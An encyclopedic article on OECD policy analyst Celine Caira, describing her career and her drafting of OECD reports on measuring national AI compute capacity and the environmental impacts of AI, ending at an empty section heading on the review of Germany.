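# Celine Caira: career and AI policy work at the OECD

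## Education, career and role at the OECD

Celine Caira is an economist and policy analyst who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris. She previously advised Canada's federal innovation minister. At the OECD, she researches and drafts reports for governments, mainly on the computing power countries need for AI, AI's environmental effects, the future of AI, and investment in trustworthy AI. She has also coordinated a panel of outside specialists who advise the OECD on AI computing power and AI's environmental effects.

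### The OECD's work on AI

Member countries use the OECD to compare policies, gather statistics and agree on common standards. Delegates from their governments sit on its committees, while Caira belongs to the secretariat, the permanent staff that does most of the research and writing.

In 2019 the member countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard for trustworthy AI, and in 2024 they revised them. The Principles, which are not legally binding, are the starting point for much of Caira's work. Under the Principles, everyone involved in AI should pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as protecting natural environments. The OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022), whose drafting Caira co-led, gives this as one reason to measure those impacts. The Principles also commit governments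 to fostering "a digital ecosystem for trustworthy AI". The OECD's *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), whose drafting Caira led, counts computing infrastructure as part of that ecosystem.

The OECD publishes its AI data, records of national policies and reports on a public website, the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which also has a blog called The AI Wonk. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a separate initiative but has since joined with the OECD's AI work in what the OECD.AI page *AI Risk & Accountability* calls "an integrated partnership". The two were still separate in 2022, so the environmental report opens with a note that it reflects the opinions of the GPAI experts involved and not necessarily the official views of GPAI's members.

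The OECD secretariat gets outside advice from the OECD Network of Experts on AI and its expert groups, whose members come from government, business, universities and civil society. Caira's group was the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which met online every three or four weeks from April 2021. The OECD set it up to help build what the page *AI Compute and the Environment* describes as a basic framework for understanding, measuring and benchmarking AI computing capacity within a country. When the environmental report went to press, the group's co-chairs were Keith Strier of the chip company NVIDIA, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and Jennifer Tyldesley, a British government official.

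The group needed a definition that both engineers and policy makers could use. It defined AI compute as one or more layers ("stacks") of hardware and software that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. The definition covers processors, memory, storage and networks, along with the software that makes them usable for AI, but not data or algorithms, which the OECD treats separately.

Machine-learning systems need compute for training and inference. To train a model, developers choose an algorithm and calibrate it, normally by running large amounts of data through it. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an output. For a translation system, training is the developer's weeks of computation before launch, and inference happens each time a customer has a sentence translated. The difference matters for policy because a country might have enough compute to run other people's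 models but far too little to train its own. The expert group calls unequal access to compute a "compute divide". This divide can exist between rich and poor countries, or between companies and university researchers in the same country.

### Education and early career

Caira took an honours Bachelor of Arts in political science, economics and French at McGill University in Montreal, then a Master of Public Policy and Governance at what is now the University of Toronto's Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy, where she held a Cadario scholarship. In Young Diplomats of Canada's *Delegate Report* (2018), she thanked Paul Cadario, a former senior World Bank official, for support and mentorship that had let her focus more closely on research at the school. Her biographies give no graduation years, but the past tense of that remark suggests that she had finished the master's, or nearly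 finished it, by 2018.

She also holds a certificate from the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School, but her biographies do not name the subject. The OECD's *Celine Caira*, a speaker profile, lists the certificate. RegHorizon's *Celine Caira*, also from her OECD years, does not, and neither does the biography from her time as a ministerial adviser. The certificate may well be the most recent of her three qualifications, but this is weak evidence because it could have been left out to keep the other biographies short.

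Young Diplomats of Canada's staff profile, *Celine Caira*, gives the fullest account of Caira's early jobs. She started as a policy and constituency assistant at Toronto City Hall. She then moved to the Social Enterprise Branch of Ontario's Ministry of Economic Development and Growth, where she helped develop and launch the province's first social impact bond. Under such a bond, private investors pay for a social programme up front, and the government repays them if the programme reaches agreed results.

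Caira then held several posts with the United Nations in Geneva. In 2018 she was working at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, where she carried out evaluations on intellectual property. She also helped to produce reports on the whole UN system for the Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, and covered press briefings and high-level events for the UN's television and radio service. These other posts are undated.

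That year Young Diplomats of Canada, an organisation that sends young Canadians to international meetings, took a delegation to the OECD Forum in Paris. Caira went as communications coordinator and led the production of the organisation's first podcast, made with Beyond the Headlines. The delegates discussed trade, voter participation, housing and the skills that future jobs would require. It was her first visit to the OECD. In a signed reflection afterwards, she wrote that it was "one of my dreams to work for the OECD in the future" and that she had already applied for jobs there.

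In the reflection, Caira also repeated an estimate that automation could eliminate millions of Canadian jobs within 10 to 15 years, and argued that Canada had to invest in "a dynamic and modern workforce" to lead in innovation. She saw promise in digital tools, such as big data to detect corruption. These themes were ordinary for a 2018 policy conference, and she hardly mentioned AI itself.

Caira's last post before the OECD was senior policy adviser to Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry. She advised on subjects including the economic recovery from COVID-19, vaccines and biomanufacturing, foreign direct investment and intellectual property. During this time, she stayed involved with Young Diplomats of Canada as programs coordinator and podcast adviser.

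### The move to Paris and the role there

Caira joined the OECD between 2020 and September 2022, though no public biography gives the year. She was still in the minister's office during the pandemic, and the earliest dated evidence of her at the OECD is the environmental report, which the responsible committee approved on 28 September 2022. She is unlikely to have joined shortly before then. She led the drafting of the report, which drew on a literature review, a public survey and a long series of expert interviews, so she had presumably been there for some months.

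Every OECD biography gives her job title as economist/policy analyst, but the biographies differ in how they describe her office and her part in the expert group. The 2022 and 2023 reports place her in the OECD's Digital Economy Policy Division. Her undated OECD.AI profile, *Celine Caira*, places her in the "AI Unit" of a "Division of Science, Technology and Innovation", although Science, Technology and Innovation is a directorate on the cover of the 2023 blueprint. By April 2025 the OECD had a Division for AI and Emerging Digital Technologies.

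The same profile is out of date in another way. According to its text, Caira leads "the coordination and analytical work" of the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, but the labels beside the text give the group's name as AI Compute. They also link her to the Expert Group on Trustworthy AI Investment, which the text does not mention. This suggests that somebody added the label later without updating the biography. The label does not show what she does for the investment group. The most recent item on the profile is a blog post from March 2024, so the page was still changing then.

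BSC Brussels' *Celine Caira*, a page on a course provider's site, repeats the OECD.AI text word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. The profile *Celine Caira* by the Research Coordination Network on the Digital Economy and the Environment is worded differently. In it, she "helps to manage" the compute group and leads work to promote the AI Principles. "Helps to manage" and "leads the coordination" probably describe the same job, the first more modestly. Caira ran the group's work from inside the secretariat, while the co-chairs presided over the group.

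The OECD.AI profile also mentions AI country reviews, in which the OECD examines one country's AI policies and recommends changes. For Caira, the main example is the review of Germany.

### Colleagues

Karine Perset, the senior figure in the OECD's AI work for much of Caira's time there, gave input to both the environmental report and the compute blueprint. In April 2025, she was acting head of the AI division and oversaw the Observatory, GPAI and the expert network, according to SCAI's *Karine Perset* (2025). Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026, according to her profile, *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*.

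The colleague named most often alongside Caira is Johannes Leon Kirnberger. As a consultant on AI and climate, he led the environmental report with her, then reviewed the compute blueprint, and he also co-wrote two blog posts with her. He was also a link to GPAI. CEIMIA's *Measuring the environmental impacts of artificial intelligence compute and applications* lists him as a project manager at CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of AI expertise whose project team supported GPAI's side of the report.

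Lucia Russo, an economist in the AI unit, led the review of Germany and wrote a paper on cloud computing with Caira and three others. Russo had worked on digital skills policy and evaluating research programmes at the European Commission, according to the profile *Lucia Russo*. Luis Aranda, also of the OECD, reviewed both compute papers and led data gathering for the Germany review.

### How the OECD credits its reports

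EconPapers, an online index of economics papers, lists Caira's main reports, the OECD blueprint and the OECD environmental report, under a single author, "Oecd". It omits her name because of how the organisation produces such texts.

In December 2021 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where member governments are represented, received a note setting out the scope of the blueprint. The expert group then took stock of existing ways to measure compute and ran a survey, which drew 118 complete responses. Caira led the drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Four more senior OECD staff gave advice and oversight, and several dozen people sent input or reviewed the text. The committee approved the paper and cleared it for public release on 23 December 2022. The OECD published it on 28 February 2023, and in June issued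 a version that replaced one from April.

By the end of this process, a sentence in the report may owe as much to a delegate or reviewer as to the person who drafted it. Some reviewers also had a commercial interest in the subject. The acknowledgements list staff of NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Intel and IBM, which all sell the chips or computing services that the blueprint is meant to help governments count. Including them makes sense because they hold data that the OECD cannot easily get elsewhere, but their involvement is another reason not to quote the blueprint as Caira's personal opinion. According to the acknowledgements, she was responsible for the drafting, which is a substantial credit, but they do not show which judgements were hers.

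*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* lists five authors, including Lehdonvirta and Wu, with Caira fourth and Russo fifth. The order is not alphabetical, so it may reflect how much each person did, though the byline does not specify their contributions.

According to a disclaimer on Caira's OECD.AI profile, the opinions in blog posts on The AI Wonk are "solely those of the authors" and not necessarily the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries. No committee endorses the posts, so they reflect her own views more closely than the reports do, although she wrote the two on her profile with three and six co-authors. These posts are the only items under "publications" on that page, which omits the two long reports she led.

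| Year | Publication | Caira's credited role | Where the credit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* | Led development and drafting with Kirnberger | Acknowledgements, OECD |
| 2022 | "Can AI help save the planet?" (blog post) | One of four authors | OECD.AI profile, *Celine Caira* |
| 2023 | *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* | Led development and drafting, with a contribution from Heim | Acknowledgements, OECD |
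| 2024 | "Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa" (blog post) | One of seven authors | OECD.AI profile, *Celine Caira* |
| 2025 | *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* | Fourth of five authors | Byline, Lehdonvirta and colleagues |

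## Measuring a country's AI computing capacity

In January 2021 the OECD began measuring governments' computing power for AI, according to Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021). Caira led the drafting of the main result, the 2023 blueprint.

The OECD produced its blueprint because many governments had written national AI strategies without checking whether they had enough AI compute to carry them out. For example, a ministry that promises to train a large AI model in the national language will need many specialised chips, perhaps for weeks. If the country has none, the ministry must rent them abroad or drop the plan. At the time, the OECD's database held more than 800 AI policy initiatives from over 69 countries and territories. Many countries were paying for supercomputers or cloud services, usually for science in general, but few had assessed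 how much AI compute they had or needed.

The expert group also worried that gaps in access to compute would grow unnoticed. Within countries, companies were training more and more of the largest models, and universities could no longer afford to keep up. The group feared that emerging economies would fall behind other countries if their governments could not make informed investments.

### Why the existing figures fell short

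The best-known international data came from the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. China ranked first by number of machines in November 2022, with 162 (32% of the list) to the United States' 127. But it ranked third by total measured speed, with 11%, behind the United States with 44% and Japan with 13%. Total speed is also a flawed measure, because a single job cannot run across several supercomputers, so ten slow machines are not equivalent to one that is ten times as fast.

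The Top500 also does not separate AI from other work, such as climate modelling. One large cloud company, which the OECD did not name, estimated that its business customers spent only 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, split fairly evenly between training and inference. Counting all that computing as AI compute would have overstated the total at least tenfold. The estimate predates the generative AI boom, so the share is probably much higher now.

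It is also unclear what counts as a country's own compute. A data centre in Germany might belong to an American company, and a German company might run its AI on servers in Ireland. The OECD let governments decide whether to count either.

### The planning method

Under the blueprint, a government first asks how much AI compute the country has, how much it needs, and how it compares with other countries.

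The kind of computing capacity a government should fund depends on what it wants from AI. If it wants breakthroughs in a field such as medicine, it should "scale up" by paying for a few large systems that can train the biggest models. If it wants AI to spread through the economy, it should "scale out" by paying for many smaller systems. Thailand and Indonesia have done this by supporting small clusters of AI computers in universities, though a good laptop can be enough for a student.

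The government then works through capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

**Capacity** is the compute that a country has available and uses. Officials first take stock of supply. They ask how much general-purpose compute could also run AI, and how much compute is in data centres, in the cloud, or on devices such as phones. They also ask who provides it and how much of it people can actually get. For demand, they ask which industries and researchers need AI compute, for which applications, and whether for training or inference. They then forecast supply and demand, considering advances in hardware and new uses of AI that might matter to the economy. After that, they keep monitoring, checking how much of the equipment will soon be obsolete and whether the country could cope with a chip shortage.

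Inference usually takes more compute than training over an AI system's lifetime, so a country that plans only for training may underestimate its demand. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but developers train a model only a few times, while users may run it millions of times.

**Effectiveness** is about whether people can make good use of the compute. The blueprint divides it into four parts:

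- *People*: Does the country have enough workers who can set up and run AI hardware and software? How do their skills differ from AI skills in general? Do people from different disciplines and backgrounds have a say in the plan?
- *Policy*: Do the country's laws suit AI, or do they create needless paperwork? Has the government considered partnerships with foreign cloud companies, or subsidies for researchers' laptops?
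- *Innovation*: Who pays for research on new computing technology, and is the result open source? Do training programmes need updating as the technology changes?
- *Access*: Can universities, public bodies and companies afford the compute, and do they have the right to use it?

The access questions would reveal a compute divide within a country, because a national total can seem adequate even when university researchers have almost no computing capacity.

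**Resilience** covers security, sovereignty and sustainability. Assessing it means asking how much of the compute is inside the country and under its laws, who owns it, and what the country would gain or lose by using compute abroad. It also means asking whether the compute is safe from cyberattacks and whether the supply of chips would survive a global shock. Sustainability includes wider environmental effects, but the main question for planners is whether the electricity grid can support the compute the country wants.

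These questions give a government a useful checklist, but no formula for turning the answers into a score. The OECD found that AI compute was too complex to measure in a single unit. Some of the questions are also much harder to answer than others. A ministry could list its country's main cloud providers in a few days, but it would probably need a national survey to find out how much AI compute every industry needs.

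### The survey and the gaps

The expert group aimed its 2022 survey at people who knew about AI compute. Of the 118 who completed it, only 27% said their organisation measured its AI compute capacity. Another 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it, and 20% did not know. Of the respondents, 52% had trouble getting enough AI compute. Cost was the most cited main barrier (44%), followed by expertise (20%) and availability (13%).

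The sample is small and self-selected, and people who struggled to get compute had more reason to respond, so the 52% could be too high. I expect the finding on measurement to err in the other direction, since organisations that employ specialists in AI compute are probably more likely to measure it.

A handful of companies dominate the market and treat data on their capacity and customers as commercial secrets, so the OECD relied on public data, academic papers and experts. It looked mainly at machine learning and left out the compute needed to clean and process data before training.

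The OECD identified six gaps:

1. National AI policies do not include detailed measures of AI compute.
2. Countries need to collect more data, using common terms and standards.
3. Policy makers know too little about how much compute AI systems need, especially for inference.
4. Statistics rarely separate AI compute from general-purpose compute.
5. Workers need better access to training in the relevant skills.
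6. Governments need a better picture of the supply chains for AI compute, so that they can prepare for shortages.

The OECD softened its main claim about these gaps after publication. The February 2023 abstract said that "no country today has data on" its national AI compute capacity. In the June revision, the OECD changed "data" to "sufficient data". The original claim was too strong, because the report contains supercomputer figures for 34 economies and mentions a 2020 Canadian assessment of research computing needs. The new wording is easier to defend but vaguer, since the OECD did not define how much data would be sufficient. Both versions also state that no country had a targeted plan for AI compute. The OECD page for the report still has the stronger wording, so readers may well see it first.

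### Counting cloud regions

The Tony Blair Institute also tried to fill the gap, but its *State of Compute Access* tracked clusters of Nvidia's A100 chips only at a global level. In October 2025 the OECD published the working paper that Caira co-wrote with Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which sets out a way to compare countries. It puts into practice the part of the blueprint that covers how much AI compute a country has.

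The paper covers only the public cloud, computing power that anyone can rent from a commercial provider. It leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private clusters. *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's blog post about the paper, gives several reasons for this choice. Small companies, universities and public agencies can all use the public cloud, and its providers publish more information than the owners of other facilities do. Its physical location matters because nearby servers respond faster, data centres can bring jobs and investment, and a government can regulate what is on its territory.

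The method has four steps:

1. Choose the cloud providers. The full method covers nine, which together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.
2. List each provider's cloud regions, the physical locations where it hosts data centres whose computing power customers can rent.
3. Record which types of AI chip each region offers, using the providers' websites and the pages where customers order services.
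4. Group the regions by economy, and sort the economies by whether their regions can support training, only inference, or neither.

The results in the blog post come from a smaller pilot in 2023, which covered six providers. The researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud compute that could support training. Four more had compute suitable for inference but not for training large models. The other 21 of the OECD's 38 members had no public cloud AI compute.

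The pilot is not directly comparable with a count that uses all nine providers. A country could move up a class without any new data centres if the researchers added a provider that was already present there.

The method's main weakness is that it records whether a country has a type of chip but not how many. In a hypothetical example, country A has one cloud region with 400 chips suitable for training, and country B has ten regions with 20,000 such chips each. The method puts both in the top class, although country B has 500 times as many chips. Publishing the number of regions alongside the class would help a little, but readers still could not tell a small region from a huge one.

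Leaving out government computers can understate a country's AI computing capacity. Finland and Italy each had one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2022, but neither machine counts toward this measure.

According to the OECD post, the method gives "a limited picture" but uses public information, which is cheap to collect and which anyone can check. The alternatives depend on figures that companies rarely disclose. The post adds that the results should not be treated as a definitive measure of success, because a country might reasonably choose to build its own supercomputer or rent compute abroad.

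I find this convincing as a defence of making the map, but less so if governments use the map to rank themselves. The method is most informative about countries at the bottom, because if none of the nine providers offers AI chips in a country, local users have to look elsewhere for them. It shows very little about how much compute countries in the top class have.

### The updated data and the OECD.AI Index

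The OECD has since changed the method. Its *AI Compute* page on the Observatory still describes a count of cloud regions, but the notes to the data describe a smaller unit, the availability zone. Each region contains one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres. Software now collects the data from seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, CoreWeave and Oracle.

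Each zone gets a tier based on the best chip it offers. Tier 1 chips can handle training, fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a new task) and inference. Tier 2 chips can handle fine-tuning and inference, tier 3 chips only inference, and tier 4 chips no AI work. The tiers are broad, so Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, is in tier 1 along with the far more powerful B300.

The new version still does not record the number of chips. One of its indicators, the share of a country's zones in each tier, could also make small countries look better than large ones. A country whose only zone is in tier 1 would score 100%, while a country with six of its ten zones in tier 1 would score 60%.

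According to their abstract, Lehdonvirta and colleagues intended the cloud data to feed into the OECD.AI Index, which scores how well countries are carrying out the OECD AI Principles. The OECD (2026) published the Index that February in *The OECD.AI Index*. The Index combines 28 indicators, some from the Observatory and some new. Lucia Russo, a co-author of the cloud paper, is among those credited.

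It is not clear whether the cloud measure is one of the 28. The OECD planned for the Index to capture AI compute, so it probably includes some measure of compute. However, the scores are for 2023 and 2024, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026), and the results published from those years come from the six-provider pilot. The same summary describes the Index as modular, so the OECD could add the cloud measure later if it is not already included.

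### What newer counts show

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, three of the working paper's authors, applied its method to nine providers in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) and also looked at who owned the data centres and who made the chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which draws on the Oxford research, counts 33 countries with AI compute, 24 of which have compute suitable for training. Compute appears less widespread in estimates of its quantity than in these country counts.

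*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates computing capacity from the electrical power capacity of data centres built for AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates computing power itself, and Digital Today, a Korean news site, has reported its figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) gives a rough figure for data centres of all kinds. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* reports the OECD's figure for the share of cloud regions.

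| Source | What it measures | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| OODA Loop | Number of cloud regions with advanced AI chips | US and China together: nearly half |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | Capacity of all data centres | US: roughly half |
| *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* | Power capacity of identified AI data centres, 2024 | US: 67% |
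| Digital Today, citing Epoch AI | AI computing power | US: about 75%; China: about 10% |

These estimates use different methods, and none is exact, because cloud companies do not publish how their capacity is spread across countries. Still, the United States and China have nearly half of the AI-ready cloud regions but about 85% of the computing power. This large gap would make sense if American regions contain far more chips than most others and much American compute is in private clusters that the cloud count leaves out.

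The divide between rich and poor countries is also wide. In June 2025, high-income countries had 86% of the world's top 500 supercomputers and 97% of those machines' total capacity, according to the World Bank. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), and African researchers and companies have had to rely on cloud regions abroad, usually in Europe or the United States.

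Governments are doing more about compute than they were in 2023. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 projects meant to give countries more control over their AI, and 59% of them are for infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. But strategies still do not match capacity. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared 117 policy documents with what countries actually have. They found that policies tend to name familiar things, such as large language models, and overlook the materials, chip packaging and networking equipment behind them. In some countries, the strengths that policies named differed from those the government had.

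## Measuring the environmental effects of AI

The 2023 blueprint covers the environment only briefly, under resilience. Caira and Kirnberger had already led the full report on the subject, published on 15 November 2022. They presented it that day in an online session during COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt. According to the OECD's page on the launch, the panel included Costa Rica's deputy energy minister, a former International Energy Agency (IEA) analyst, and Keith Strier of NVIDIA. At COP28 a year later, Caira moderated the OECD's session on using AI and connectivity to make energy grids greener.

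The report draws on a literature review, interviews with more than 25 experts, and the same survey as the blueprint. The OECD took no measurements of its own. The interviewees included employees of Google, DeepMind and Amazon Web Services, as well as academics such as Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had called for standard ways of reporting how efficient AI models are.

### Direct and indirect impacts

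The report separates direct from indirect environmental impacts, a distinction the OECD took from a 2001 paper that Berkhout and Hertin wrote for the organisation. Direct impacts come from making, running and discarding AI hardware, and indirect ones from what AI applications change elsewhere. If a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, the electricity for the computers is a direct impact and the fuel its vans save is an indirect one. If cheaper delivery leads customers to order more, the extra trips are also an indirect impact.

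Direct impacts fall into four stages:

1. **Production** runs from mining metals to making chips and assembling servers. One estimate for 2015 put the emissions from producing the world's data centres at 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 15% of data centres' total emissions. That share grows as operators switch to clean electricity, because emissions from running the equipment fall and emissions from making it do not. Some researchers think it could eventually pass 80%.
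2. **Transport** matters much less. The few available estimates put it below 5% of an AI system's lifetime emissions, and some put it below 1%.
3. **Operation** uses electricity and water, and causes emissions if the electricity comes from fossil fuels. Data centres use water for cooling, and power stations use more to generate their electricity. Only a third to a half of data centre operators compiled and reported their water use.
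4. **End of life** means recycling or dumping old equipment. Information and communication technology accounts for about 12 million tonnes of electronic waste a year, a quarter of the world total. Much of the world's electronic waste ends up in developing countries.

The OECD found AI-specific indicators only for the operation stage, and mainly for energy and emissions. For the other stages, it had to rely on data about computing equipment in general.

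National totals can also hide local damage. American data centres use less than 1% of the country's water, but many of them are in the west, where they compete with farms and hospitals for scarce water.

Indirect impacts are harder to measure because AI has so many uses. The report mentions beneficial uses such as software that finds leaks in city water pipes, and Climate TRACE, a coalition that uses AI with data from over 300 satellites to track emissions. But AI can also help companies find and extract oil, and shopping recommendations can make people buy more. Efficiency gains can also lead to a "rebound effect", in which a service becomes cheaper and people use it so much more that some or all of the savings disappear.

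The OECD proposed a single test for indirect impacts, which compares the energy, water, carbon and other resources that an application saves with those it uses. This is the right comparison, but the report gives no standard method for making it.

### What power usage effectiveness leaves out

Many data centre operators report a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

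Suppose a data centre uses 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in a year, including 10 GWh for its computing equipment. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. The other 2 GWh go to cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The ideal PUE is 1.0, which means no overhead. Lefdal Mine, a data centre in a former Norwegian mine, guarantees a PUE of 1.15 using cold sea water.

PUE is useful for spotting wasteful cooling, but it can get worse even when a data centre uses less electricity. For example, new servers might do the same work with 8 GWh instead of 10 GWh, while the overhead stays at 2 GWh. Total electricity use would fall from 12 to 10 GWh, but PUE would rise from 1.2 (12 ÷ 10) to 1.25 (10 ÷ 8).

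The ratio also leaves out carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity. With the same PUE of 1.2, the original data centre would emit 9,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if its electricity had a carbon intensity of 800 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 600 tonnes at 50 grams.

*Artificial intelligence and climate change* (Polizzi, 2026) points out that the timing of electricity use also matters. Google has bought enough renewable energy to match its annual electricity use since 2017, but a company can do that and still use fossil power at night. Google therefore set a second goal of running on carbon-free electricity every hour of the day by 2030.

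PUE also excludes water use and the emissions from making the equipment. A data centre could lower its PUE by using more water and less electricity for cooling. The ratio does not show whether the computers are doing useful work, such as forecasting floods, or training a model that nobody will use.

The OECD recommended looking at several measures together. Carbon usage effectiveness divides a data centre's emissions by the energy its computing equipment uses. In the example, it would be 0.96 kilograms per kilowatt-hour with the dirtier electricity and 0.06 with the cleaner. Water usage effectiveness divides the litres of water the data centre uses by the same energy figure. Neither measure covers manufacturing or whether the computation was worth doing.

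### The 2022 figures and newer ones

The report's energy figures are now mainly of historical interest, as they describe a decade in which data centres did far more work with hardly any more electricity. The report used IEA estimates that data centres consumed 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2014 and 200–250 TWh in 2020, about 1% of the world's electricity in both years. Another study found that their computing work grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by 6%.

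Electricity use by data centres is no longer flat. It surged in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that it could double to roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This implies that data centres now use about 500 TWh a year, at least twice as much as in 2020. The 2022 report warned that the flat trend might not last and cited a forecast of 783 TWh for 2030, but even that forecast now looks too low.

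The report's figures for Ireland dated quickly. It put data centres at 11% of the country's metered electricity use in 2021 and cited scenarios in which their share might reach 23% by 2030. Their share had already passed 20% when the Bangkok Post published *Mitigating the climate costs of AI*, an opinion piece that discusses the release of DeepSeek's energy-efficient models.

All these figures cover data centres as a whole, which also store photos, stream films and process payments. For AI's share, the OECD had two main figures, both from companies:

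- *Google*: Machine learning used less than 15% of Google's energy in each year from 2019 to 2021. The report's summary rounds this to "about 15%", which is slightly too high. The number comes from a study by Google's David Patterson, whom the OECD also interviewed.
- *An unnamed cloud provider*: This is the same 7–10% estimate that appears in the blueprint. It is a share of customers' spending, so it could differ a lot from AI's share of electricity.

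Google's figure and the cloud provider's both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the provider's near-even split between training and inference is probably out of date. Inference accounts for 80–90% of AI's computing power, according to an environmental brief from Bowdoin College that cites MIT Technology Review. The two estimates measure different things, but one would expect a large shift towards inference after AI gained so many users.

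### The five measurement gaps

The report ends by listing five gaps in what governments know. Progress on closing them since 2022 has been uneven, and most of it concerns data centres in general.

In 2022 researchers and companies used different terms and indicators, and reporting was often optional. Both problems have since eased. The Lisbon Council's *Sustainable Computing For A Sustainable Planet* (2024) cites the common rating scheme for data centres that the European Union set up that year. According to a German-language Greenpeace report, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act includes a duty to use waste heat, and a tool called AI Energy Score measures the impact of AI applications. But a data centre's rating does not show how much of its energy goes to AI.

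The OECD wanted more data on countries, companies and individual AI models. The credits of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* show that the agency now has analysts working on data centre demand and efficiency, so global estimates should be better than they were. Company reporting is still patchy. Greenpeace complains in a report that Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services report either rising emissions or incomplete data, though only the incomplete data are a measurement gap.

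Separating AI's environmental effects from those of other computing has become only a little easier since 2022. Companies now build some data centres specifically for AI, and researchers can estimate the power capacity of those sites. In data centres that mix AI with other computing, the problem is much the same as it was. According to the OECD page *AI Compute and the Environment*, Caira's expert group is still gathering data from major AI computing companies on how much energy AI compute uses.

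The OECD asked for more research on AI's impacts beyond electricity use and emissions from operation, including those on water and biodiversity and those from mining, manufacturing and waste. A later literature review, *The Environmental Benefits and Harms of AI*, found that research on greener AI still overlooks hardware production, logistics and end of life. This gap matters more as operators buy cleaner electricity, because manufacturing then accounts for a larger share of the remaining impact.

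Most research on AI compute came from rich countries, although the OECD expected poorer ones to suffer more of the damage. The OECD proposed no indicator for this gap, which is a matter of fairness as well as measurement, so it is hard to tell whether it has narrowed. Africa's tiny share of the world's data centre capacity suggests that the underlying compute divide remains.

### "Can AI help save the planet?"

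Two days after the launch, Caira, Kirnberger, Strier and Lee Tiedrich published "Can AI help save the planet?" on The AI Wonk. Tiedrich, a law professor at Duke University, co-chaired the GPAI project that had worked on the report. According to the summary on Caira's profile, the post's main point is that "AI computing has positive and negative effects on the planet."

The committee-approved report makes the same argument more fully. It says that AI must be "part of the solution" because it can save energy and speed up the development of clean technologies, but that governments must also measure its footprint. The idea appears in a later pledge, published at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, which asks countries to support AI while making sure that it has sustainable power, according to The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026).

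Estimates of the energy AI saves are less reliable than measurements of the energy it uses. A meter can record how much electricity a data centre uses, but working out what an AI application saved requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose an office installs AI to control its heating, and its gas use falls by 15%. Some of the fall might be due to a mild winter or to staff working from home. To separate these causes, the owner would need to compare the office with similar buildings that did not install the system.

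The report cites three consultancies' estimates of how far AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions: 4% by 2030 from PwC, 5–10% by 2030 from Boston Consulting Group, and 16% by 2025 from Capgemini. The highest estimate is four times the lowest and has the earliest deadline. The OECD noted that such firms use different methods and often do not publish them. The consultancies expected large benefits, but their estimates are poor evidence of how large the benefits would be.

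Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, examined prominent claims that AI benefits the climate. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic research and 36% cited no evidence. Most were about older, narrower kinds of machine learning, but Joshi attributes most of the growth in AI's energy use to generative AI. Joshi found no case in which a consumer generative AI tool had led to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions.

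This is a campaign report, and a claim without a citation can still be true. But the distinction between kinds of AI matters. If a small forecasting model helps a grid use more wind power, that is a good reason to run that model. The benefit does not offset the electricity used by a chatbot, unless the grid operator could not have had the forecasting model without the chatbot.

There is more careful work on the benefits. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate how much AI applications could cut emissions in three sectors, including power and food. These are potential cuts, so a government would still have to check whether they happened.

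The objection does not justify counting only direct effects, because some of AI's harms are indirect too. Extra oil production and rebound effects are as hard to measure as energy savings, and leaving them out could make AI look cleaner than it is. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues for including both direct and indirect effects. The post's main point, that AI can have both good and bad effects, still holds. It is a modest point because it does not imply that the good effects are larger, and the evidence in the 2022 report cannot settle which are.

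### The review of Germany

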